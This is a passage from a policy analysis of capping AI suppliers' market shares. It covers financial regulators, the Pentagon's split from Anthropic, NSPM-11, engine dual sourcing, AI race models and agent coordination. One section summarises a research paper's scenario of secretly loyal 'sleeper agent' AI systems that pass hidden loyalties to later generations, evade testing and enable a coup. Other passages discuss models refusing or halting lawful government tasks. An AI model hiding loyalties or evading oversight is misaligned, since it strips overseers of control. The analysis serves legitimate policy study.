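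Designation might even increase concentration if banks see a supervised supplier as the safe choice. A bank's managers may find it easier to defend a contract with a company that three regulators inspect than one with an unknown competitor. The FCA stresses, however, that designation is not the same as authorisation, which financial firms need before they can operate.

### What financial authorities say about shared AI models

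The main financial authorities have warned about dependence on a few AI providers, but none has recommended limiting a provider's share. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, examined the AI supply chain in October 2025. In its announcement, the FSB (2025) highlighted how critical the main suppliers had become, how concentrated they were and how hard they might be to replace. It advised authorities to monitor these dependencies.

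According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB said authorities struggled to track risks such as reliance on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour because they had too little data. A year later the FSB published 12 practices for financial firms, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes as voluntary. The last is for firms to manage their dependence on AI suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain, but it sets no limit.

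The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, published a report by its scientific advisers in December 2025. They warned about concentration among AI providers and about financial firms using similar models. They proposed remedies including competition policy, changes to capital and liquidity rules, and circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

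The Bank of England has been the most specific about what could go wrong. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank said advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

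#### When every model is right

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee was also concerned that AI agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can react. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

Suppose many people let AI agents manage their savings, and news breaks that a bank may be in trouble. Each agent protects its owner by moving the money elsewhere. If all the agents act within minutes, the bank may fail even if it could have survived a slower withdrawal.

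A share cap would help only if different providers' agents responded differently. With four providers, one provider's agents might wait for confirmation while the others withdrew immediately, and the bank would lose less money in the first hour. But withdrawing quickly is the sensible choice for each saver, so better agents would probably behave more alike. A delay on large automated withdrawals would slow every provider's agents.

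The danger is still mostly in the future. In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. About 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The committee considered there to be limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are using simulated markets to study how AI portfolio managers behave together.

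#### How concentrated the suppliers are

British financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. Wraight reported that suppliers' products made up 53 per cent of the AI systems that mattered most to these firms in 2026, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Across all their AI systems, the share rose from 17 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2026.

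Buying AI from outside creates a monoculture only if firms choose the same suppliers, and the best available figures on that are two years old. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that the top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of all the model suppliers firms named, while the top three cloud providers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers named.

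Three companies shared 44 per cent, so one of them could exceed a 30 per cent cap only if the other two together had less than 14 per cent. The cap might therefore not have restricted any model supplier in 2024. However, the survey counted how often firms named each supplier, so a supplier that handled millions of loan decisions counted no more than one that summarised emails.

In 2026, a group of industry members in the AI Consortium, a discussion forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA, saw a more concentrated market, with few alternative suppliers of models and of the computing power to run them (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Their evidence came partly from a survey of their own professional contacts, and their views are not Bank policy. If they are right, a cap would be hardest to apply where concentration is greatest, because banks would have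 few other suppliers to use.

Another group in the consortium noted that correlated errors, unlike an outage, might become visible only when somebody compared results across firms.

Individual banks would struggle to make that comparison because they often know little about the AI systems they buy. In the 2026 survey, 77 per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24 per cent said the same of systems from outside suppliers. Most relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances. A bank could therefore hire a second supplier to reduce its risk without realising that both products ran on the same model.

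## The Pentagon: from one AI supplier to several

By the summer of 2025 the US defence department had agreements worth up to $200 million each with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. However, it depended on Anthropic alone for AI on its classified systems. The department has since brought in other suppliers, but it has announced no limit on how much of the work any one supplier may do.

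Anthropic was the first of the suppliers to join the Pentagon's classified systems, which was a slow process. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret projects. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms.

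Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the company had become "deeply embedded". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael thought competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside their customers.

### The dispute over usage limits

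In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. It asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

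Both limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not see how the department used its models.

Michael became alarmed after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor whose software included Claude, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next raid. Ma quotes him describing a "whoa moment" when leaders saw they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

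On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. At the same meeting, he threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He would hardly have needed that threat if another model had been ready to replace Claude. A senior official had already said that any break with Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

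Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

Hegseth applied that label under two different laws, and two courts have since disagreed about it. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

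The judges also emphasised different dangers. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained" models shutting down unexpectedly during an operation. Both points can be true, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will do so without any action by its maker. Every copy would also refuse the same request, so this is the kind of common-cause failure a share cap is meant to contain.

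A mild case had occurred in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

### Seven months to replace one supplier

The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August 2026. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move was complete by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays a BBC report. That was a little over seven months after Trump's order.

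The United States was at war with Iran for part of that time, and the military was still using Claude in the campaign in March. Michael said that Maven, the Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence, had switched "months ago", so the department seems to have moved some of its most urgent work first. But in January, no other model was authorised to replace Claude if it suddenly failed.

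A share cap would have made the department prepare alternatives earlier. But with a 30 per cent cap in 2024, most classified work would have had to do without AI until several more models had passed vetting, a process that had taken Anthropic 18 months. A rule that let the first supplier serve everyone for a fixed period, and required a second supplier by the end of it, would have avoided most of that delay.

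How well the replacements perform is unclear. Michael, who had led the break with Anthropic, told reporters that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results. Another official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features such as the ability to build AI agents, so the remark isn't evidence that the new models are worse.

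### Eight companies but fewer models

Michael told a conference in Washington, "We were single-threaded on one vendor," and promised that this would never happen again. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* lists the eight companies that had made new agreements with the department: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

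The eight companies provide fewer than eight independent models. Oracle mainly provides cloud computing, for example, and Nvidia is best known for chips. Several of the eight could also run the same model on their servers. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president who works with the Pentagon, said the department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers".

Waldron expects different models to suit different tasks, such as writing code, analysing data and choosing targets. If the department picks the best model for each task, it could have four suppliers overall and still use a single model for all its targeting. A fault in that model would affect every targeting decision, because the other three suppliers' models would be used for other tasks. A share cap applied to each decision domain would forbid this, but a rule based only on the department's number of suppliers would not.

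Waldron also said that officials don't want to commit fully to one model because six months later they may need to "go all in on another". Michael made a similar point in September, saying that the leading developer changes from month to month. Being able to switch helps if a supplier falls behind or withdraws. It helps less against a hidden flaw, because the whole department could move together from one flawed model to the next. The department doesn't appear to publish each model's share of its work, so outsiders can't tell whether it is dividing the work among models or only keeping the ability to switch.

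### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

Trump made supplier diversity official policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", although the department began using Claude Gov two months into Trump's current term. The memorandum directs national security agencies to use "diverse suppliers", large and small. It gives the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors".

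NSPM-11 doesn't cap any supplier's share, set a minimum number of suppliers, or require an agency to keep a second model ready. An agency could sign contracts with five developers, send all its work to one of them, and still comply. A classified annex, due in early September, may contain stricter rules.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that a mission depends on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

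This addresses Michael's fear that a supplier could interfere in the middle of an operation, and it doesn't limit any supplier's share. The approval rule could also stop an untested update from reaching every machine at once, as one from CrowdStrike did. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to wait for permission to fix it, and the provision doesn't protect against a mistake that was already in the model when the government accepted it.

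NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The termination rule works against the aim of having many suppliers, since each company dropped leaves one fewer. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, so a supplier that is hard to replace may keep its contract longer than others.

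By late 2026 the clearest results were at the Pentagon, which had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil over the summer and finished moving its classified work off Claude. No agency appears to have published the revised purchasing process that was due in October.

### The government switches off two models

Export controls can also lead to the loss of a supplier. One week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models off for everybody.

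The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were off by the end of that night. Customers therefore had a few hours to react, while the defence department had given itself six months. The government let Anthropic partly restore Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and general access resumed on 1 July.

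There is little evidence of how much this disrupted users. Anthropic apologised to its customers, but neither it nor the government seems to have estimated the losses. The damage was probably limited, because both models were too new for many organisations to have built their work around them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The same order would do much more harm to a hospital or bank that had relied on one of the models for years.

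A second supplier would have been only a partial remedy. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A customer could have had trouble getting the newest model from either company. Both companies answer to the same government, so capping each one's share doesn't make them independent of its decisions.

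NSPM-11 doesn't cover this danger, because it bars companies and adversaries, but not the government, from disabling military AI. Where a model runs may matter more here than the number of suppliers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the public because customers reached it through the company's own service, but it can't shut down a copy on the Pentagon's classified systems. Similarly, if a bank ran its own copy of a model, the supplier couldn't suddenly switch it off, though a government could still order the bank to stop using it.

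### When American law allows a single supplier

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires federal agencies to let all qualified companies compete for a contract, with seven exceptions. For example, an agency can buy from one company if only that company can meet its needs, or if the need is so urgent that a delay would cause serious harm. Other exceptions apply when open bidding would reveal secrets or when the agency has to keep a particular supplier in business for an emergency. The agency usually has to justify such a purchase in writing, and poor planning doesn't count as a reason.

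The Act governs how agencies choose suppliers but does not limit how much they depend on any one of them, so an agency can hold a fair competition and give the winner all the work. Existing dependence can also justify giving the same supplier more work, because once only one model is authorised for classified systems, only one company can meet an immediate need there.

Much AI buying falls outside these rules anyway. OpenAI's $200 million agreement, for instance, was an "other transaction", a type of arrangement that the defence department uses for prototypes and that is exempt from most procurement law.

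A less familiar provision of the same law works in the opposite direction, allowing the head of an agency to exclude a company from a competition to create or keep a second source, if this would probably lower costs or if the country would need the extra capacity in an emergency. The Pentagon could therefore reserve part of its targeting or intelligence work for a second AI developer without a new law.

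#### Two makers of fighter engines

The best-known case of deliberate dual sourcing involved fighter engines. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only company making engines for the F-15 and F-16. Its F100 engine tended to stall and wore out sooner than expected, and the Air Force thought the company was too slow to fix these problems. The Air Force therefore paid General Electric to develop a competing engine, the F110, from a bomber engine.

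In February 1984 the Air Force split the next year's engine order, giving General Electric 120 engines and Pratt & Whitney 40. The two companies then competed every year on price, reliability and warranties in what newspapers called the Great Engine War, and the later splits were closer to even.

The government spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the new engine and improving the old one, and the Air Force needed two sets of spare parts and mechanics trained on both. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, cited estimates that the first four years of competition had cut purchase costs by about 30 per cent and lifetime costs by about 21 per cent. These estimates depend on a guess about what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor. The improvement in the engines is easier to see, since both companies had to offer better warranties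 to win orders.

The Air Force did not cap either company's share. General Electric's 75 per cent in the first year would have exceeded almost any cap, and the prospect of winning or losing that much work made both companies try harder. With two suppliers and a 50 per cent cap, each would be certain of half the orders whatever it charged. A 60 per cent cap would leave a fifth of the orders to compete for. A regulator who wants low prices as well as protection against shared faults therefore needs either a looser cap or more suppliers than the minimum the cap requires.

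For the F-35, a newer fighter, the Pentagon made the opposite choice. It cancelled General Electric's alternative engine in 2011, after spending about $3 billion on it, because it did not expect the savings to cover the remaining cost. Every F-35 has a Pratt & Whitney engine, and when one of these engines caught fire in 2014, the Pentagon grounded the entire fleet until inspectors had checked the aircraft.

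A second AI supplier might cost less than a second engine, because the companies have already developed their models for other customers. Most of the extra expense would come from vetting, integration and training, which took a long time in Anthropic's case.

### A hidden loyalty in every system

Unlike engine trouble, which is visible, a model secretly serving someone other than the government might pass every test. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that governments should therefore buy military AI from several independent providers. The paper is about future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning and cyber attack, not the models now in use.

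Today a coup needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. An army that has replaced its soldiers with AI systems no longer has that safeguard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how the head of an AI company could exploit this:

1. The company replaces most of its staff with AI systems that obey its chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, with no human employee in a position to notice.
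3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it.
4. The army buys the company's systems, which behave normally until the chief executive decides to seize power.

Testing might not catch a model's secret loyalty to the chief executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models with a goal that stays hidden until a certain signal appears, and a company far ahead of its inspectors could hide one better. If the army bought everything from that company, every AI system it used would have the same loyalty. If it bought from several, the chief executive would still face the other companies' systems.

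The protection gained from using several providers depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Suppose that each provider has a 5 per cent chance of supplying secretly loyal systems, independently of the others. With one provider, the whole army has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. With four equal providers, the chance that enough of the army is compromised for a coup falls to 1.4 per cent if the coup needs at least half the army, but rises to 18.5 per cent if a quarter is enough.

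Forethought's own account of past coups suggests that a quarter could sometimes be enough, since a few battalions have succeeded where they could keep other forces from intervening. A share cap would therefore work best if the rest of the army could act quickly without the compromised systems, and if no provider's systems controlled the communications or weapons that everyone else relied on. How the army divided up the systems would also matter. If each base used a single provider, a plotter could take over whole bases, but mixing providers within every base would leave no unit entirely under the plotter's control.

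Independence is also a strong assumption. A foreign intelligence service might plant the same loyalty at two companies, or one company might use another's model to help train its own.

Having several providers would not protect against a president who openly demanded AI systems that put his orders above the law, if every company agreed to supply them. Forethought treats this as a separate danger. It recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers should make their models refuse to assist coups and put the same restriction in their government contracts.

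### Whether several suppliers weaken safety limits

Those contract terms may be harder to obtain from a government that has many suppliers. A company that refuses to drop a safety limit can influence its customer only if the customer would struggle to replace it. Anthropic kept its two limits for about two years while no rival matched its position on classified systems. When the department wanted the limits removed, Hegseth pointed to other vendors that had "never raised" such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

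Michael planned to offer every company the same terms because he wanted "redundancy", and he described the eight agreements as support for "all lawful use cases". A developer that now asks for a stricter limit knows that the department can turn to seven other companies.

But the events of 2026 don't show that having several suppliers caused the loss of the limits. In January, before the department had a second supplier on its classified systems, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Anthropic was then about as hard to replace as a supplier can be, and it still lost the business. The government is also the only customer for American military AI, which gives it great power over any supplier. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that it may try to compel a supplier because that supplier is indispensable.

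Competition did not remove every restraint. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, though Amodei dismissed it to his staff as "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Employees who can find work elsewhere may keep some influence over their company's terms, even when the company has little influence over the Pentagon.

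People also disagree about whether a supplier should have this power. Hegseth objected that a private company should not be able to veto lawful operations. A company that can make the army accept good limits could also make it accept bad ones. Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail and that they were not yet safe for these two uses. A general without that knowledge might learn of the problem only after a mistake has killed someone.

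A share cap would affect bargaining differently from the Pentagon's current free choice of suppliers. If four companies supplied the Pentagon under a 30 per cent cap and one withdrew over a safety limit, the other three could legally do only 90 per cent of the work, so each supplier would keep a little leverage. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could drop one with little disruption. Even with four, a company acting alone would risk its whole contract and only slightly inconvenience the Pentagon.

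Suppliers would not need leverage if Congress wrote the limits on military AI into law, because no company could then win work by offering to ignore them. NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance but doesn't settle what the law should forbid, which was Anthropic's original objection. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. If Congress doesn't act, the limits will depend largely on what the department is willing to accept, however many companies it buys from.

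## Effects on coordination and on the race between AI developers

A customer that divides its work among several AI suppliers helps keep several developers in business. If developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another, paying more of them to compete could make AI more dangerous, even as it protects customers from any one company's faults. But a share cap also limits what a developer can gain by winning, so it may weaken the incentive to race.

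### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

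Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Teams don't care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a competitor's place is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

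*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With a *μ* of 0.5 and an *e* of 1, it is 75 per cent for two teams and 88 per cent for four. A team in a crowded race probably won't win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting its precautions.

Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, which makes skill much more important than risk-taking, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. With a *μ* of 0.5, the same change raises it from 78 to 86 per cent. If everyone's capability is public, extra teams increase the risk because the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and the runner-up is usually closer.

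### How a 30 per cent cap changes the prize

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include customers, but its enmity parameter, *e*, can represent the commercial gap between winning and losing. If the winner takes the whole market, *e* is 1. Under a 30 per cent cap with four developers, the winner serves 30 per cent of the market and the other three split the remaining 70 per cent equally, at 23.3 per cent each. Each loser's share is 78 per cent of the winner's, so *e* falls to 0.22.

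The risk depends on *e*, the gap between winning and losing, multiplied by *n*, the number of developers. A cap that doubles the number of developers makes the race safer only if it cuts that gap by more than half.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same two forces in more detail. Each AI company, or lab, decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of them all. However, a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the risk falls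 to 48.7 per cent. With the prize and each lab's own stake held fixed, the risk is 53 per cent for two labs and 81 per cent for four.

In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent) and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The factor *κ*, set at 0.075, measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. The race is faster when the threshold is higher.

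The two papers' formulas give a rough estimate of a share cap's effect, although neither paper considers one. Under a 30 per cent cap with four labs, the prize is the gap between 30 and 23.3 per cent of the market, so *π* is 0.067 and the threshold is 2.5 per cent. The threshold for two labs without a cap is 5.0 per cent.

| Developers | Rule | Risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model (*μ* = 0.5) | Risk in Gan's model |
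|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No cap | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | No cap | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | No cap | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 30% cap | 44% | Under 33% |
| 5 | 30% cap | 76% | 53% |

In both models, four developers under the cap race less dangerously than two without it, but five race about as dangerously as those two. With four developers and a 30 per cent cap, the winner gets 30 per cent of the market and the losers get about 23 per cent each. With five, the losers get only 17.5 per cent each, so winning matters more. A cap of exactly 1/*n* would remove the commercial reward for winning, but every developer would already be at its limit, so none could take over if another failed. Raising the cap to allow for this would give developers more reason to race.

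The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25 per cent, at which the prize explained less of the danger. Gan's main figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab also brings its own danger, a cap that attracts more labs looks worse.

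### Whether the reserved customers pay for more developers

A cap adds competitors to the race only if the customers it reserves for them bring in enough money to develop leading models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a second project has a reason to enter once revenue is more than double the cost of training. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

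Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market is worth $50 billion a year, and four companies would have 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of it without a cap. Only the top two would cover their costs. Under a 30 per cent cap, the leader earns $15 billion and the others can earn $11.7 billion each if they split the rest evenly, so all four can afford to compete.

If the market is worth just $30 billion, only the leader covers its costs without a cap. With a cap, even the leader earns only $9 billion, which is too little to cover its costs, and frontier development slows unless investors make up the difference. The same cap can therefore support two extra competitors or leave no developer able to cover its costs, depending on the size of the market relative to development costs.

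A cap may slow progress by reducing the leading company's revenue. Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant company can use its profits to build more powerful models sooner, and can pressure suppliers of chips and talent. But spreading the same money over more companies could lead them to spend less of it on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

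Runners-up might not fund frontier research, since they could serve their guaranteed customers with an older model or a copy of a competitor's. That would limit the number of developers in the race, but some of the systems in use would be less accurate.

Being behind may encourage AI developers to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

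These findings are tentative, since Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. If the effect is real, a cap could make matters worse by keeping trailing developers in the race, or better by assuring them an income even if they don't catch up.

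*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms are more likely to release AI prematurely when their technologies are more alike. It also describes the opposite problem, in which firms wait to learn from a competitor's experience. A cap that divides the market among near-identical models could intensify the race while providing little protection against shared errors.

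### A developer can grow outside the cap

The calculations for a 30 per cent cap assume that the cap covers every market a developer could win. If it covered only AI systems used for lending in one country, a developer could still dominate hiring there and lending everywhere else. Suppose there are four developers and capped domains make up a fifth of the world market. If the winner takes 30 per cent of the capped domains and all of the uncapped ones, it gets 86 per cent of the total. The other three, sharing the remainder equally, get less than 5 per cent each.

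A narrow cap probably wouldn't fund more competitors, because 5 per cent of the market is unlikely to pay for a frontier model. If such small shares did keep two extra developers in the race, the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model would rise from 75 to 87 per cent, and the prize for winning would be almost as large as before.

The largest advantage in the race between developers may come from using AI to speed up their own research. A developer could pull far ahead this way without selling its AI to anyone, and a cap on deployment would not count the copies it uses internally.

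Slowing only some developers has a limited effect. In Gan's main scenario, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow only a little. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A national cap would have the same weakness if it slowed only the companies that rely on that country's customers.

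### One AI project or several

Some people want to stop the race by merging the competitors. In a research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should combine their AGI development in a single project. Their best guess is that this would be harmful on balance, though they are very uncertain.

The argument for a single project is that having several creates more chances for one to fail. If each of four developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of building an AI it can't control, the chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. The other three developers' caution may not help. A single project could also pause at a dangerous point without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and it could put all its safety researchers to work on one system. A thief who wants a leading model needs to break into only the least secure developer, so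 guarding one project well might be easier than guarding four.

Forethought accepts parts of this case but doubts that the benefits would be large:

- **Racing.** Regulation could restrain competing Western developers without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine each other's products and some customers prefer safer ones.
- **China.** Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China could respond by centralising too, and a project created to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down.
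- **Theft.** A single project would probably have better security, but it would also be a more valuable target. The government could help several companies protect themselves.
- **Power.** One project would face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and it would have little commercial reason to share its best systems. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier, and gives it more weight than the other considerations.

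The argument about power is the most persuasive, because a government could more easily abandon a single project's internal checks than recreate competitors it had merged. But the conclusion depends on how likely a loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept their argument about power and still prefer one project, if a merger would substantially lower that risk.

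Later work has added arguments for and against merging developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues for keeping several developers, because companies that all build ever-larger language models can miss a different approach. He cites the surprise in America when the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheaper models that rivalled American ones. Corrigan also notes that competition tends to increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it. However, faster innovation may be a drawback for someone worried about racing.

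Gan suggests that developers could slow down without merging. In the main scenario, a common limit on research would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. The developers would have to accept the limit even though each could gain by breaking it. Existing cooperation doesn't include a limit on speed. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Even regular meetings to agree on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A cap that increases the number of developers would make such agreements harder, because each new company would have to join and the others would have to check that it complies.

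The debate now also covers international designs. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. In a 2026 interview for Forethought, Hadshar discussed running such a project as commercial infrastructure, like the satellite network Intelsat.

A share cap is compatible with some forms of centralisation. Forethought suggests that a central project could train and test a model, then share it with several companies that adapt it and sell access. Each company could stay below a cap on providers, so no company's outage would stop a whole domain. But every product would be based on the same model, and a cap on model families would forbid that. A regulator would have to choose between the safety benefits of one carefully tested model and protection against a flaw the tests missed.

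### When separate agents share a resource

A single system might also coordinate better than several. AI agents increasingly book appointments, spend money and use computing power on behalf of different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where people wanted more of something than was available.

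In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. With the model Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved 64 per cent. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents did anything. In another setting, programmers had to get their changes into shared software before a deadline. The gap there was narrower, with teams at 81 per cent and a coordinator at 92 per cent.

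In the third setting, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When details of a patient's condition arrived over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 57 per cent of patients and the coordinator for 93 per cent. When all the details came in one call, teams succeeded for 93 per cent and the coordinator for 97 per cent. In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and travel, a coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. Agents often confirmed an order before reading the message that contained the request.

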